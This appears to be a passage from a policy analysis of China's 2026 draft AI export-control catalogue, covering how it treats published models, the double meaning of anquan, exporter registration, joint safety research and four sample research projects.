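| Kimi K3 | Size | Open version available | Published version excluded |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Size | Open version available | Published version excluded |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank; its 1.6 trillion parameters are below the size threshold | Fully open | Excluded |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Size | Closed | Restricted |

These are a journalist's classifications. The commerce ministry hasn't named any models.

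The exclusion covers only what is already public. Token Runner points out that new open-source releases are not exempt, although they qualify for automatic licensing, which lets a company export almost as soon as it reports. An American researcher can take a method outside the Export Administration Regulations by publishing it, without asking anyone, whereas a Chinese company that wants to publish a restricted model would first have to go through the licensing system. If approval is automatic, the burden is small, but officials still get a record of every release and a chance to intervene.

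A developer that releases a model's weights may still keep the training data, intermediate checkpoints and failed experiments private, and these remain subject to the draft if they count as core technology. A foreign researcher can then examine DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights but may be unable to find out how the model came to behave as it does.

The rule for unpublished papers is less clear. The American exclusion also covers drafts meant for publication, but the Chinese one refers to technology that papers have already made public. A professor in Beijing who wants to discuss a new alignment method with a colleague in Toronto before publication may not be able to rely on the Chinese exclusion. The method may be unrestricted anyway, since most AI methods match no entry in the catalogue, but for work on a restricted model the professor would have to check whether an entry applies.

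As in the United States, the exclusion does nothing for a team that keeps its test suite secret for safety reasons.

### Keeping AI "under human control"

The commerce ministry gives safety-related reasons for the draft. Its stated aims include preventing misuse and "ensuring that AI remains under human control", as translated by Chan (2026) in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*. Safety researchers usually use such a phrase to mean that a system should not act against its operators or resist being switched off.

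The ministry's main example is AI that generates malicious code, which it warns non-state groups or other hostile parties could use against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. This danger is misuse rather than loss of human control, because whoever uses the software still controls it. An export ban addresses misuse reasonably well. The two concerns overlap, though, because the ministry also refers to AI that drives the process autonomously, and software that rewrites itself could escape even its makers' control.

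They overlap much less in the rest of the list. Requiring a licence to export a model with 2 trillion parameters doesn't make the copy in Hangzhou easier to supervise. It may usefully limit the number of places where someone could remove the safeguards. But it doesn't fix a fault the developer has missed, and it could delay a foreign researcher who might have found it.

Chinese commentators also give reasons other than human control. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics, said in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that updating the catalogue helps prevent cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". 荣 writes of "technological sovereignty" and connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta, which the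 Chinese government prohibited in April 2026. These reasons explain the entries on chips and large clusters, and the concern with changes of ownership, better than human control does.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both safety and security. English-speaking governments have deliberately chosen between the two, as when the American and British AI safety institutes dropped "safety" from their names. A Chinese official can write *anquan* and leave the choice to the reader or translator.

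The commerce ministry's statement on the draft uses the Chinese word *anquan* in several senses. English reports of the statement translate it as "security" in "security bottom line" (Chan) and as "safe" in "safe, well-regulated, and orderly technology exports" (Global Times). The ministry also uses it for national security, for the common security of humanity, and, in the passage on biomedicine, for protecting people's lives and health. The name of the department that issued the announcement also contains *anquan*, and the English version of another notice, MOFCOM (2026), translates that name as the Bureau of Security and Control.

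The ambiguity matters most in the ministry's first reason for the AI entries, which is that the technology should be *anquan* and controllable. The sentence is mainly about who can obtain the technology if the word means "secure", but also about how the technology behaves if it means "safe". The examples that follow fit "secure" better, though the wording allows both readings.

Chinese has more exact terms than *anquan*, and they better indicate whether a document concerns systems that disobey their operators. The ministry uses 失控 (*shikong*), loss of control, when it proposes that countries work together on the risks of AI spreading and getting out of control. Researchers can write 对齐 (*duiqi*) for alignment.

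The same difficulty affects attempts to classify Chinese research funding. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, is among the largest publishers in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count of AI safety articles, so public money evidently supports such work. But a Chinese budget heading or call for proposals that used only the word *anquan* could cover protection against hackers, filtering of a chatbot's political answers, and research on deceptive models. Nobody could tell from that word alone how much of the money was for AI safety research.

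### Registration and joint research

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November 2026, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register before they transfer a technology on the proposed list. This applies when they sell a technology to a foreign party, license it for use abroad, or transfer control of its owner to a foreign party. The ministry can also require registration in other cases.

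Registration, which is not a licence, requires exporters to decide for themselves whether their technology matches the list, then report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. They must also register transfers that were already under way on 16 October. According to the commentary by 玉渊谭天, DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered for open release and overseas licensing. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models, so registration didn't give the company its first access to foreign markets.

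Early commentary focused more on trade than research. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that an export control is usually not a ban, while the trade lawyer Ting Peng warned that registration could affect investments and company deals. Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Chan that global access to technologies was becoming more fragmented. None of them discussed joint safety research, so its prospects have to be judged from the rules.

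Under those rules, joint research that uses overseas resources and work on international standards could qualify for automatic licensing, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). This relief doesn't depend on the aim of the research, so a Chinese team using a British university's computers might benefit whether it was studying deception or training a stronger model. The ministry also promises further help for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, again without a special category for safety.

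None of the draft catalogue's entries match agreed procedures for reporting accidents, which Bucknall and colleagues rate as low risk. In September, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about advanced AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Reporting that a model has caused an accident shouldn't require a licence, as long as the report doesn't explain how to build the model.

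The draft could make it harder to verify claims about how much computation a training run used. Foreign inspectors might want to know how more than 10,000 chips exchange data and recover from faults, and the draft restricts that technology. The two governments could design checks that reveal less, or China could license the disclosure, but a safety purpose alone would not permit engineers to share the details.

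### The four sample projects under the draft

The table assumes that each team works in China and wants to share its work with a partner abroad.

| Project | Unpublished work | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Vision in rare conditions | Probably free, unless the data entries apply | Excluded |
| Training on human preferences | Restricted if it counts as core technology of a model that passes a test; otherwise probably free | Published method excluded |
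| Interpretability tool | Tool probably free; weights and checkpoints of a restricted model need a licence | Tool excluded; unpublished weights still controlled |
| Test suite for dangerous abilities | Possibly restricted, and possibly prohibited in part | Excluded, but available to attackers |

Whether the camera team needs a licence depends more on its data than its method. The model is too small to meet the size test, and no entry described above covers recognising pedestrians. But video from city streets can show faces, number plates and sensitive sites. If officials classed some of it as important data and treated the camera system as a model covered by the important-data entry, the team would need a licence even though the system only helps cars avoid people.

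An interpretability team could work freely on an open Chinese model and publish a tool that anyone can use. If the team used the same tool on ERNIE 5.0, it could probably share general findings, but a detailed description of the model's structure might reveal core technology.

The test suite comes closest to the prohibited class. A task in which a model looks for flaws in a power company's software may need an automated system for finding such flaws, which would be restricted. Any AI included in the suite to test defences by writing and varying malicious code would be prohibited. The team could apply for a licence to send the flaw-finding system to the AI Security Institute in Britain, but would have to leave out the malicious-code component.
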